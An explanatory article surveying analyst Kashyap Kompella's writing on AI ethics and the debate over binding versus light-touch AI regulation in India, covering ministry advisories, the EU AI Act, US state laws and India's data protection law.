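# Kashyap Kompella on regulating artificial intelligence in India

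## Who Kashyap Kompella is and what he has written about AI rules

Kashyap Kompella is an Indian technology analyst who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), its ethics and its regulation. He runs an advisory firm, RPA2AI Research, teaches at business schools and has co-written two guides to AI for lawyers. His columns touch on whether AI needs its own laws or whether existing law and voluntary good practice are enough. The European Union adopted a dedicated AI law in 2024, while India so far has none and relies on general statutes, official guidance and notices from its technology ministry. Kompella's known writing deals far more with American rules and companies' own conduct than with Indian policy, so applying his arguments to India takes some care.

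### Training, business and interests

Kompella came to AI regulation from engineering, finance and software reviewing. TechTarget, a technology publisher that carries his articles, lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering, an MBA, a master's in business law and the CFA charter, a qualification for investment analysts. He earned the law degree in 2011, according to his own listing on Thinkers360, a website where consultants and speakers list their work. That year he also took a diploma in intellectual property law, with a dissertation on valuing patents, and in 2014 he added a certificate in public policy. During those years he also wrote book-length evaluations of business software for Real Story Group, an analyst firm.

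He had also tried to build AI products. GreenVeda, a start-up he co-founded in 2011, made three prototypes in 15 months, including an image-recognition app for hair salons. The company failed, but Kompella writes that the experience still helps his firm "separate hype from reality". He founded RPA2AI Research in January 2018. (RPA is robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks.) Two months later he published a 25-point checklist to help investors judge whether products sold as AI really had AI at their core.

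The firm advises corporations, venture capital and private equity investors, and government agencies on AI investments, governance, audits and ethics. Kompella's profile at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the business the same way. An AI audit is an outside check of a system against a set of criteria. Kompella is a certified auditor, and according to destinationCRM, a trade magazine's website, his certification comes from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes such criteria.

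Kompella has a stake in the rules he writes about, because a law obliging companies to have their AI systems audited would bring work to firms like his. In *The AI Bill of Rights* (2023), a column on a set of American principles for automated systems, he wrote that credible third-party auditors "will have a key role to play". The author note beneath the column describes him as an adviser to companies and start-ups and does not mention audits. He may also have an interest in lighter rules, since some of the investors and start-ups he advises would presumably prefer them. These interests don't make him wrong about auditors. Somebody has to check whether a company keeps its promises, and a company that checks itself has a reason to be lenient, but his claim needs support from people who do not sell audits.

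Kompella also teaches. India Speakers Bureau, which represents him, lists visiting posts at the business school BITSOM and the Institute of Directors, and guest lectures at the Indian Institute of Management in Bangalore and the Indian School of Business. His students include lawyers, company directors and MBA candidates. In 2019 he joined a committee on ethical AI for business at IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

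### What he has published

Kompella's early articles on AI are written for the people who buy and run it. His only confirmed article in Mint, an Indian business daily, is *Edge AI: The new frontier of digital transformation*, published on 3 July 2018. Edge AI runs on or near the device that collects the data instead of in a distant data centre, and the article is about making money from that data. Mint also consulted him as an expert for reports on deep-technology start-ups in October 2019 and the language model GPT-3 in September 2020. He has no known Mint column on AI regulation, so any account of his views has to rely on his columns in the American trade magazine *Information Today*, an article in The Hill and the published descriptions of his books.

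Kompella began writing about ethics in 2019, treating it as an engineering problem. In *Architecture of Ethical AI Applications*, published in EContent magazine that August, he described AI bias as repeated errors in machine learning models that lead to unfair or even illegal outcomes, and offered design principles for avoiding it. *Practical Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for companies that he co-wrote, came out in September and covers algorithmic bias among the ways a project can go wrong. In March 2020 he began writing about AI ethics for *Information Today*, whose readers are mostly librarians and other information professionals. He first discussed what AI ethics is and why it is needed. In May he presented two documentation tools, data sheets and model cards, and in July he discussed trolley problems, the thought experiments in which every available choice harms someone.

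Between October 2020 and October 2021 he wrote eight columns for BusinessLine On Campus, an Indian financial newspaper's outlet for business students. For the first, he asked GPT-3 what a manager should understand about AI, cut the irrelevant parts of its answers and printed the rest. Most of the later columns are lessons on topics such as how machine learning differs from ordinary software and the use of AI in recruitment. The column closest to policy is *Fighting against AI bias*, of 3 March 2021. He begins it with the natural expectation that a machine without human prejudices and with far more data should decide more fairly than a person, then asks what AI bias is.

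In these years, governance was something a company did for itself. In a podcast interview in January 2021, Kompella argued that people must stay constantly involved in AI projects and that governance helps prevent both bias and failure. Ten days later, he gave a talk to science and engineering professors whose message was that we are "right to be excited about AI but wrong to ignore AI Ethics".

Kompella began to write more about public rules in 2022. On 3 February he and James Cooper, a law professor at California Western School of Law in San Diego, published *No, China is not winning the AI race*, an opinion article in the Washington newspaper The Hill. They contrasted American strengths, such as research universities and venture capital, with Beijing's abrupt rewriting of the rules for its technology industry. They also welcomed American disputes over facial recognition, including San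 Francisco's ban on its use by the authorities, because they expose the limits of AI and help to settle how people may use it. They claimed that countries with strong data protection produce better AI because developers there face closer scrutiny. They gave thin support for this claim. Their one example was American rules on fair lending and credit bureaus, and the United States, the country they expected to lead, had no general federal privacy law at the time.

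By then his *Information Today* column was called "AI Ethicist" and covered a wider range of topics. In *Animal Welfare and AI Ethics* (2022), Kompella asks how a machine should choose between harming an animal and damaging property, and complains that no major initiative deals with the effects of AI on animals. His *Responsible AI Starts in High School* appeared in the magazine's last issue of 2022. The column on the American principles came next, and its subtitle describes them as a small step in the right direction.

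*Artificial Intelligence Versus Artists?* (April 2023) concerns copyright and image generators, which vendors had trained on billions of pictures copied from the web. The issues are whether vendors must ask artists first or pay them, and whether they could do either with millions of creators. Kompella observes that American courts had generally treated the copying of web content as fair use, an exception in copyright law, and points to the photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI. He concludes that law can lag behind technology and that "we must codify the new rules of engagement", but doesn't propose what the rules should be. This is fairly typical of his columns, which are about a page long and better at describing problems than proposing solutions. He then wrote about norms for generative AI tools in *Pandora's Bots* (May 2023), and in the November/December issue he warned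 about anthropomorphism, the habit of treating software as if it were a person.

Since 2024 he has written more for lawyers. *Is International Regulation of AI Moving in the Right Direction or Moving at All?* (2024) appeared under his name in Legaltech News on 31 October. His two books with Cooper, *A Short & Happy Guide to Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers* (2024) and *A Short & Happy Guide to AI Governance and Regulation* (2025), are from the same period. California Western School of Law (2026) held a launch event for the second on 23 January 2026. He has also continued to write for the business press, and in June 2025 destinationCRM published his article on investors' interest in voice AI.

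### Data sheets and model cards

The two tools Kompella presented in May 2020 came from AI researchers, and both work by making developers write things down.

A data sheet describes a dataset, the collection of examples from which a model learns. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers provide a sheet for even the simplest component, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for datasets in 2018. In their abstract, quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, they ask for a record of why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. The paper includes questions for the developer to answer and completed data sheets for a well-known set of face photographs and a set of film reviews.

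A model card describes the trained model. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to state the type of model, its intended uses, how well it performs and how that performance may vary. Most importantly, a card should report test results separately for different cultural or demographic groups, or for people with different visible traits such as skin type. The paper's two sample cards cover a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

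Suppose a company buys software to rank job applicants. The data sheet might show that the training examples were one employer's past hires, most of them men. The model card would show whether the software is less accurate for women. If nine in ten applicants in the test are men, and the software judges 95% of the men correctly but only 60% of the women, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%, and a buyer who sees only that figure could miss the problem.

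Neither document fixes anything, and in 2020 developers could choose whether to write them. Lang Oreamuno, Adams and colleagues (2023) examined how far the practice had spread on Hugging Face, one of the largest public stores of models and datasets. Only 21,902 models (39.62%) and 1,925 datasets (28.48%) had documentation, and even these covered ethics and transparency inconsistently. Anyone can upload to Hugging Face, so the count mixes abandoned experiments with serious products and is a poor guide to what large vendors do. Still, five years after the proposals, most uploads lacked even this fairly simple documentation. The result is consistent with Kompella's remark, in his column on the American principles, that good practice takes longer to spread without a legal requirement.

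### Four terms in the Indian debate

*Light-touch regulation* means governing AI mainly through existing laws, voluntary commitments and guidance, with few new legal duties. Indian officials have defended it as a deliberate choice. Law School Policy Review (2026) summarises their argument that AI changes quickly and is hard to define, so a statute passed too early could be "half-baked" and discourage experiment. A light touch still leaves many laws in place. Mondaq's *AI Regulation in India*, an article on a legal commentary website, describes the Indian position as an emerging "layered framework" and rejects the claim that there is a regulatory vacuum.

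*Binding rules* are legal duties specific to AI that a regulator or court can enforce with penalties. The two approaches differ on whether to add such AI-specific duties to existing law. A bank that refuses loans unlawfully is already liable whether a clerk or an algorithm made the decision, and nobody in the debate proposes to change that. Under binding rules, the bank would have further duties because it uses AI, such as testing the system for bias before relying on it. Similarly, government guidance can recommend that a developer publish a model card, but under a binding rule a developer who doesn't publish one can face a fine.

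India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (*MeitY*) leads on AI policy. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) describe the ministry as favouring light-touch regulation. That preference may be weakening. On 9 July 2026 the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

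An *advisory* is a notice telling companies what a ministry expects of them, but it lacks the force of a statute or formal rule. MeitY issued one on AI in March 2024, then withdrew and replaced it. A ministry can do that quickly because an advisory needs no vote in parliament, which is also why companies may doubt how far it binds them.

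## The case for binding AI rules and the case for a light touch

Kompella made his clearest statements about AI law in 2024 and 2025 with law professor James Cooper. They want governments to pass enforceable AI laws before serious harm occurs. Indian officials preferred a light touch but changed their minds in mid-2026, so the arguments on both sides now bear on a law that India may write.

### What Kompella and Cooper argue

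West Academic, an American law publisher, released *A Short & Happy Guide to AI Governance and Regulation*, by Kompella and Cooper (2025), on 12 November 2025. According to the publisher's description, they argue that countries need "real legislation" before people use AI in unethical, irresponsible or dangerous ways, and that strategies that only look good on paper are not enough. They consider testing necessary but believe time is short, and hold that "non-regulation is not a plan." The description refers to countries in general and doesn't mention India. It is also sales copy of just over a hundred words, so it is better evidence of their position than of their reasoning.

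Kompella and Cooper gave more of the reasoning in an October 2024 article for Legaltech News. A year earlier, political leaders and technology executives had met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of AI. The summit produced only voluntary guidelines, and Kompella and Cooper argued that norms and ethics "come to naught" without enforcement. They called for penalties big enough to make companies behave more safely. They also objected to countries using a lack of regulation to give their own industries an edge, as they thought had happened with cryptocurrency. That objection is the most relevant to Indian policy, although the article discusses Washington, Beijing and Brussels but not India.

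Supporters of binding rules make three claims. If governments wait to legislate, people will be harmed before a law is in place. Strategies and voluntary promises don't bind anyone. Trials may be useful, but they can't replace legal duties.

### Whether harm will come before law

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), released a week before the book came out, concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now because existing statutes cover many of the harms. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording, may break the Information Technology Act or the criminal code. A developer who trains a model on people's personal data without their consent is subject to data protection law. On this view, the first claim is mistaken because existing law already applies to AI.

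Events in mid-2026 lend this some support, since the courts and the central bank responded to AI problems without needing an AI statute. On 1 July, as IAPP reported, the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts in a member of parliament's case over deepfakes. The next day the Supreme Court set aside two tribunals' orders because they relied on precedents that an AI system had made up. The Reserve Bank of India had just published draft guidance on the risks of the models that banks use, including AI models.

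In both court cases, though, the injured party could see the injury, and the law already offered a remedy. Existing law is much less useful to a person who doesn't know that software made the decision, or who suffers a harm that no statute forbids.

Policy Circle's *Grok episode* argues against a new statute after an incident in which people used AI tools to make obscene images of women without their consent. It accepts that the harm is real but proposes enforcing the law against misuse, since a new statute could slow down start-ups. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make a more general case for waiting. Writing about American lawmakers, they argue that good policy comes from experience, that early rules cut this learning short, and that legislators are more likely to err by acting rashly than by delaying.

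The argument for waiting for clear evidence of harm is good when the harm is small or reversible. It is weaker given how long a law takes to work. India passed its data protection law in 2023, but the law takes full effect only in May 2027. A government that waits for clear evidence would then have to wait for its own law to take effect.

### Whether voluntary promises are enough

The second claim is true almost by definition. CeRAI, a research centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, treats a framework as self-regulation only if companies join freely and nobody can enforce it. People disagree about whether such promises still change companies' conduct.

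The Indian guidelines rely on companies keeping their word. They set out seven principles, or sutras, and PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, sums up the priority as "innovation over restraint". The guidelines also recommend new national bodies, including an AI Governance Group, an expert committee on technology and policy, and an AI Safety Institute. These bodies could advise, study risks and coordinate regulators, but the guidelines would not give them the power to fine a company that broke its word.

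Two days after the guidelines were released, *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025), an article in the Indian business paper Mint, welcomed them as a pragmatic step and proposed using their results to judge whether India needs a dedicated AI bill. (Kompella did not write the article.) The clearest difference from the book is that Mint would try guidance first and legislate if it fails, while Kompella and Cooper want legislation in place before any failure.

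Mint's plan is sensible if somebody can tell whether the guidance is working, but this is hard to judge. The guidelines ask companies to publish reports on the risks their systems pose, and companies with bad results have the least reason to publish them. A year without bad news could mean that companies had behaved well or that they had kept quiet. The poor record of voluntary documentation on Hugging Face is not encouraging either. A fair test of voluntary rules seems to require, at a minimum, mandatory reporting.

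### Whether trials can take the place of duties

Kompella and Cooper have supported experiments in regulation. In a March 2024 opinion article on regulating digital assets, summarised by California Western School of Law (2024), they complained that some European rules had had "unintended consequences", but praised two European regimes for digital finance. One of these, the DLT Pilot Regime, lets firms try out trading in securities on shared digital ledgers while officials learn how to supervise it. Kompella and Cooper thought the United States should do the same.

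This position is compatible with the book's, though it sounds softer. The pilot regime is a binding EU regulation. Firms need permission to take part and must meet conditions, and firms outside it must follow the ordinary rules. The other regime they praised, for cryptoassets, is a full statute with penalties.

The best reply from the Indian side is that trials show which duties are worth having. A regulator who has watched twenty lenders use AI will write better rules than one who has only read about it. The guidelines therefore propose supervised trials in high-risk fields. Both camps want trials, but they disagree about how to treat companies that don't take part. Europe would impose AI-specific duties on these companies, while India would apply only its general law. Since companies with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer for supervision, trials alone will miss many of the systems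 that most need checking.

### Matthan's objection to borrowed principles

In January 2025 MeitY published an earlier report on how India should govern AI. It found no need for an AI-specific law and recommended a committee to coordinate ministries, a technical secretariat to study incidents, and training for regulators and the police. In *AI regulation report*, a review published in Mint that month, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan (2025) agreed with nearly all the recommendations but thought the reasoning behind them relied too heavily on principles from the Global North (rich countries).

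The column, which Matthan reposted online as *The Report on AI Regulation*, argues that rich countries use AI to make a society that already works well more efficient, so they can do without any use that looks too risky. India, it says, could use AI to reach people its progress has so far left out, and there may be no other quick way to reach them. The column therefore calls AI "a necessity" for India and concludes that the country should accept risks that Europe would refuse.

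Suppose an app reads chest X-rays in an Indian district that has no radiologist, and it misses one tumour in ten. It still finds the other nine, which nobody would have looked for otherwise. A hospital in Paris, which has radiologists, would reasonably reject the same app. But a rule requiring that hospital's standard of accuracy everywhere would leave the Indian patients' X-rays unread.

Kompella and Cooper's complaint about countries that compete through lax rules doesn't answer Matthan's argument, which is mainly about people who need a service, whatever happens to the companies. But that argument only works where the alternative to AI is no service at all. A large employer that buys software to sort applications already has people who can read them. The people Matthan wants to reach are also likely to be scarce in the data models learn from, so they may suffer more than their share of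 the errors. His objection is strong against copying European thresholds for every use of AI, but weak against duties for particular uses, such as hiring, where India has no shortage of human judgement.

Matthan's second worry should trouble supporters of a light touch, because the state can avoid a statute and still use heavy-handed methods. The report suggested tracing blame for AI harm through the digital records that India uses to manage consent to data sharing. Matthan replied that the intermediaries who handle these records cannot see the data passing through them or establish anyone's unique identity. They would have to become a tracking system, which would violate the privacy principles behind their design.

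### The European Union's tiers and delays

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, are legal but carry strict duties. In a third tier, companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other software, such as spam filters, gets no new duties of this kind. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

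Most of the EU AI Act's obligations concern high-risk systems. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law forum, developers of these systems must identify and address foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, manage their data properly and keep logs. The same commentary criticised late exceptions that could let dangerous systems escape the high-risk tier. Policy Circle's *EU's AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* gives the maximum fines: 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses, 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties and 1% for misleading regulators. The Act also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their system or its output, so an Indian developer with a customer in Germany has to comply.

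The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models that August. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for meeting them were not ready. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI part in May 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

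Supporters of a light touch can fairly point out that Europe wrote detailed duties before anyone could say how to fulfil them. Kompella and Cooper can reply that European companies at least know what is coming and when. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, takes a middle position, in which simplifying rules means making them more precise without reducing protections. The delay seems better evidence against too much early detail than against having a law. It also somewhat weakens the claim that legislation gets ahead of harm, since Europe has had an AI statute since August 2024 but its high-risk rules do not yet help an applicant whom a hiring tool treats unfairly.

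### Federal policy and state law in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Bowen and Lölfing (2026), in *Patchwork vs Framework*, contrast the EU's single framework with a fragmented American system in which state laws play a large part. Federal politicians have put much effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress later dropped, and in November Republicans tried to put a similar provision into a defence bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Indian law firm Khaitan & Co, in its *Global AI Brief* (2026), describes the order as centralising authority to protect American competitiveness.

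An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and states have continued to regulate AI. When Kompella and Cooper wrote in 2024, California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, the most capable ones. A narrower California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a similar law that starts on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law that also starts in 2027 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison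 Foerster, 2026) explains. Kompella has long favoured such audits, and his firm advises on them.

These laws suggest that binding rules can be simpler than Europe's. They mostly require a few rich companies to write down what they do and tell the state when something goes wrong, so they seem unlikely to burden a start-up in Bengaluru or Boston. They also leave out most everyday uses of AI. For example, a faulty hiring tool from a small vendor would fall outside all three.

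### A hiring tool that rejects applicants from one region

Suppose a private company in Pune buys a tool that shortlists job applicants. The developer trained it on past hiring decisions, which included few people from India's north-eastern states, and it learned to mark down colleges that rarely appeared in that data. Of 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 200 come from the north-east. The tool shortlists 240 of the other 800, or 30%, but only 24 of the 200, or 12%. At the 30% rate, it would have shortlisted 60 applicants from the north-east, so 36 people lost an interview because of where they studied.

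None of the 36 can discover this from a rejection letter. The pattern shows up only when someone compares results for the whole group, which only the employer and the developer can do.

| | Indian guidelines | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Should take voluntary steps against discrimination and publish a report on the tool's risks | Must check the training data for bias, test and document the tool, build in logs and human oversight, and correct faults |
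| Employer | Should give people a way to complain and deal with complaints in reasonable time | Must tell applicants about the tool, have a competent person oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs, and stop using it and report if it poses a risk |
| Rejected applicant | Can use the complaints channel, if there is one | Can ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision |
| Penalty | None under the guidelines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

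The Indian guidelines also tell both companies to obey existing law, but the claim that existing law is enough is doubtful here. The constitution forbids discrimination in government jobs based on place of birth or residence. Specific statutes cover discrimination by private employers on sex, disability and a few other grounds, but no general law stops them from rejecting people because of their region. If the Pune company ignored the guidelines, the 36 applicants would probably have no claim for discrimination. An AI law alone might not give them one either. India could close that gap with an ordinary anti-discrimination statute that doesn't mention AI.

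European law has a similar gap. In 2010 a labour court in Stuttgart held that a woman whose rejected application bore the note "Ossi", slang for an East German, had not suffered discrimination based on ethnic origin. The AI Act doesn't make regional bias unlawful in itself, but it requires the developer to look for bias that could harm fundamental rights and the employer to monitor how the tool performs, so someone would probably notice the difference between 30% and 12%. In this example, binding AI rules mainly make the bias more likely to be noticed. BasisPoint Insight's *India's AI Reckoning* made a broader case in August 2026 for Indian AI regulation that protects workers.

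### The ministry's change of position in 2026

In mid-December 2025, Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, still opposed a new law. He told a business audience that India was already "a country with many laws", IAPP reported. But on 11 June 2026 his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India needed a new law for AI because the world had changed so much since parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000.

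Krishnan followed on 3 July, saying that existing rules had coped with the first problems, such as deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He would not give a date. Later that month he pointed to the United States, once the most vocal opponent of AI regulation, which now controlled access to some frontier models. He still wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation, as IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reported. The ministry has moved towards Kompella and Cooper's position on the need for legislation but keeps much of its earlier caution about what form it should take.

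Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, covering AI safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. The ministry missed the deadline and cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December. Officials had earlier cited the speed of AI as a reason not to legislate.

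## What ministry advisories and data protection law can do about AI

Until India has an AI law, the government must rely on older tools. MeitY can issue advisories to technology companies, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (the DPDP Act) limits how companies may use people's data, including for training AI. Kompella has no known writing on the ministry's 2024 AI advisories or on the DPDP Act. His articles on privacy, which go back to 2019, cover American and European law, but some of their arguments also apply to India.

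### The March 2024 advisories

The first advisory followed a political row over an answer, posted online, that Google's Gemini chatbot gave when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, according to Deepfake Watch's *Belling The AI Cat*. On 1 March 2024 MeitY told all platforms and intermediaries (services that carry or host other people's content, such as social media) to label AI models that were unreliable or still under trial, and to get explicit government approval before deploying them in India, according to JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). The ministry also wanted a pop-up warning users that the answers could be wrong. It demanded immediate compliance, Mohanty and Sahu note.

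The notice contained no test of reliability and no procedure for getting approval. Every chatbot makes mistakes, so a cautious company could take the demand to cover every chatbot. Start-ups protested that the demand would hold back Indian AI, and the ministry replaced the notice on 15 March. Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight* reports that the new version went to eight large services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google (with YouTube), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat.

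The second version dropped the demand for approval. The ministry still asked companies to tell users that AI output might be wrong, and to mark possible deepfakes with a label or a hidden identifier. It also asked them to make sure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination, according to the *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) from the law firm AZB & Partners. The ministry didn't explain how a company should measure bias or whom it should tell about the results.

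Lawyers had several reasons to doubt the first notice. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* points out that the Information Technology Act defines an intermediary but not a "platform", so it was unclear whom the ministry was addressing. The term "intermediary" also fits AI developers badly, because an intermediary handles records on behalf of someone else, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. The Act has no provision for licensing AI models. It lets the government make formal rules, which go before parliament, but an advisory is not a formal rule. The ministry dropped the approval requirement after two weeks, before a court could rule on the notice.

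*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) takes the quick withdrawal of the notice as a sign of an agile government, while Deepfake Watch calls the notice confusing and a knee-jerk reaction. Deepfake Watch's view is more persuasive, because a few weeks of consultation would probably have brought out the same objections before the notice was issued. Start-ups protested as if the notice were binding, so an advisory can evidently frighten companies even when its legal force is doubtful. Small companies are the least able to pay for advice on whether they may ignore it.

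The ministry's powers over intermediaries also tend not to reach the companies that build AI. In January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images from photographs of women, MeitY gave the social media platform X 72 hours to act. Kazia and Kittane (2026) observe in *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* that the notice went to X as the platform's operator and not to xAI, which developed Grok.

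### The plan to make advisories binding

In 2026 the ministry turned part of its earlier advice into enforceable rules. Since 20 February, intermediaries have had to label synthetic audio and video that could pass for real. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. They have three hours to remove unlawful content after a government or court order, and two hours for certain sensitive material such as deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent.

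These rules work through *safe harbour*, which legally protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. To keep this protection, a company must take the precautions listed in the IT Rules, which the government makes under the Information Technology Act. If a user uploads a fake video that ruins a shopkeeper's reputation, a platform with safe harbour is generally not liable. If the platform has ignored the labelling rules, however, it may lose that protection, and the shopkeeper could then sue it as well as the user.

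On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed using the same mechanism for its advisories. Under the draft, which it revised on 21 April, intermediaries would have to follow MeitY's clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines, or risk losing their safe harbour. AZB & Partners report that each instruction would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and specify which intermediaries it covers.

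Those conditions would have made the notice of 1 March 2024 harder to issue, since the ministry would have had to name a provision that let it demand prior approval. But they don't require the ministry to publish a draft or hear objections first, as it did for the labelling rules, which took about four months from first draft to final text. The conditions also cover guidelines, so if the ministry reissued parts of its voluntary India AI Governance Guidelines in the required form, those parts might become binding on intermediaries without any AI law. Kompella and Cooper want enforceable duties, but they want them created through legislation, which would be a much more open process.

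The ministry took comments on the proposal until 7 May, and it was still a draft on 1 July. On 22 August an official said the ministry might bring the part about advisories into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). It is unclear whether the ministry has since done so.

The ministry continues to issue advisories. *Tell users about takedown notices* (Hindustan Times, 2 December 2026) describes one that calls on platforms to share government takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the users affected. This gives users a better chance of contesting a removal, although the advisory doesn't cover blocking orders under a separate section of the Information Technology Act. A rule making advisories binding could therefore help users as well as restrict them, depending on what the ministry put in them.

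### Consent and public data under the DPDP Act

The DPDP Act is a statute with fines, so it clearly has legal force, but it has been slow to arrive. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, and an expert committee reported the next year, as Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn* recounts. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, and the government published the detailed rules on 13 November 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs. the GDPR* (2026).

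The Act takes effect in three phases. The provisions creating a Data Protection Board, which can impose fines, took effect in November 2025. Registration of consent managers, intermediaries through which people can give and withdraw consent in one place, was scheduled for November 2026. Companies' main duties, including the duty to obtain consent, start in May 2027. IAPP reported that the ministry held a closed-door consultation in January 2026 on shortening some deadlines, but in March Kazia and Kittane still gave May 2027 as the date when the Act would take full effect.

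Consent under the Act must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous". The company has to say which data it wants and for what purpose, and the person has to agree by a clear action. A company doesn't need consent for certain *legitimate uses* listed in the Act. For example, someone who types personal details into a chatbot to get an answer has volunteered them for that purpose, so the company may use them to reply. Employers may also process data without consent for employment purposes, which Kazia and Kittane think allows broad use of AI in managing staff.

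The largest gap for AI training is the exemption for public data. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else has published because a law required it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such general exemption, so a company that collects public profiles in the EU still needs a legal ground for using them. Kazia and Kittane suggest that the Indian exemption may give developers a competitive edge.

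Nath and Dhar (2026), in *An Analysis of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023*, describe the Act as an attempt to balance data-driven innovation against people's autonomy. The Act favours innovation when the data is public. A woman who put her career history online in 2015 to find a job could hardly have foreseen that companies would train models on it, and the Act gives her no right to object or even to find out. Bharucha & Partners, in *Data privacy protections need to study how AI is trained*, complain that developers of large language models often don't clearly disclose how they gather data or how much of it is personal.

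### A model trained on profiles and customer records

Suppose a lender in Jaipur wants a model that predicts who will repay a loan. It copies 100,000 public profiles from a networking site and adds the records of 20,000 of its own customers. The table shows the legal position from May 2027.

| Training data | Does the DPDP Act apply? | What the lender owes the person |
|---|---|---|
| Details people posted publicly about themselves | No | Nothing under the Act |
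| Details about a person in someone else's public post | Probably, unless a law required the publication | Notice and consent, unless a legitimate use applies |
| Customer records | Yes | Notice, consent to the training, a way to withdraw it, and secure storage |

Kazia and Kittane write that data scraped from public web pages and profiles will fall outside the Act, but the exemption covers only data made public by the person it describes or by someone legally required to publish it. If Asha writes on her public page that her brother Ravi has lost his job, that fact is still protected, because Ravi did not publish it and no law required Asha to. Software that copies pages in bulk can't easily separate exempt data from protected data, so the lender may hold a good deal of protected data without knowing it.

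Customers gave the lender their income and repayment history to get a loan. Training a new model on customer records is a different purpose, so the lender must explain the training and ask for consent to it. Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) likewise distinguishes data from users and private databases, which need consent, from publicly available data.

If 500 customers later withdraw their consent, the lender must stop using their records and erase them, unless another law requires it to keep them. Removing the records' influence from the finished model is much harder, because training spreads each record's influence across millions of numbers. The cleanest solution is to train the model again without the 500 records. The lender could argue that it doesn't have to, since under the Act a withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. That argument would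 be weak if the model could still reproduce a customer's details. Kazia and Kittane suggest avoiding the problem by training on anonymised data where possible.

The lender must also protect the records and report a data breach within 72 hours. If it fails to take reasonable precautions against a breach, it can be fined up to 250 crore rupees (about $28 million).

### Kompella on privacy by design

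Kompella wrote about a similar conflict between privacy and training in *Smart Speakers Should Embrace Privacy by Design*, a Speech Technology column of 9 December 2019. Newspapers had revealed that Amazon and Apple staff and contractors listened to recordings from people's homes. A Californian bill would have banned companies from collecting and storing such recordings without explicit consent. Kompella took the privacy complaint seriously, but explained that speech recognition improves when people review recordings and correct the software's mistakes.

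His answer was *privacy by design*, which means building privacy protection into a product from the start. He wanted companies to ask for permission before collecting data and let users opt out at any time. He also wanted companies to explain who has access to the data, where and how long they store it, and whether they share it.

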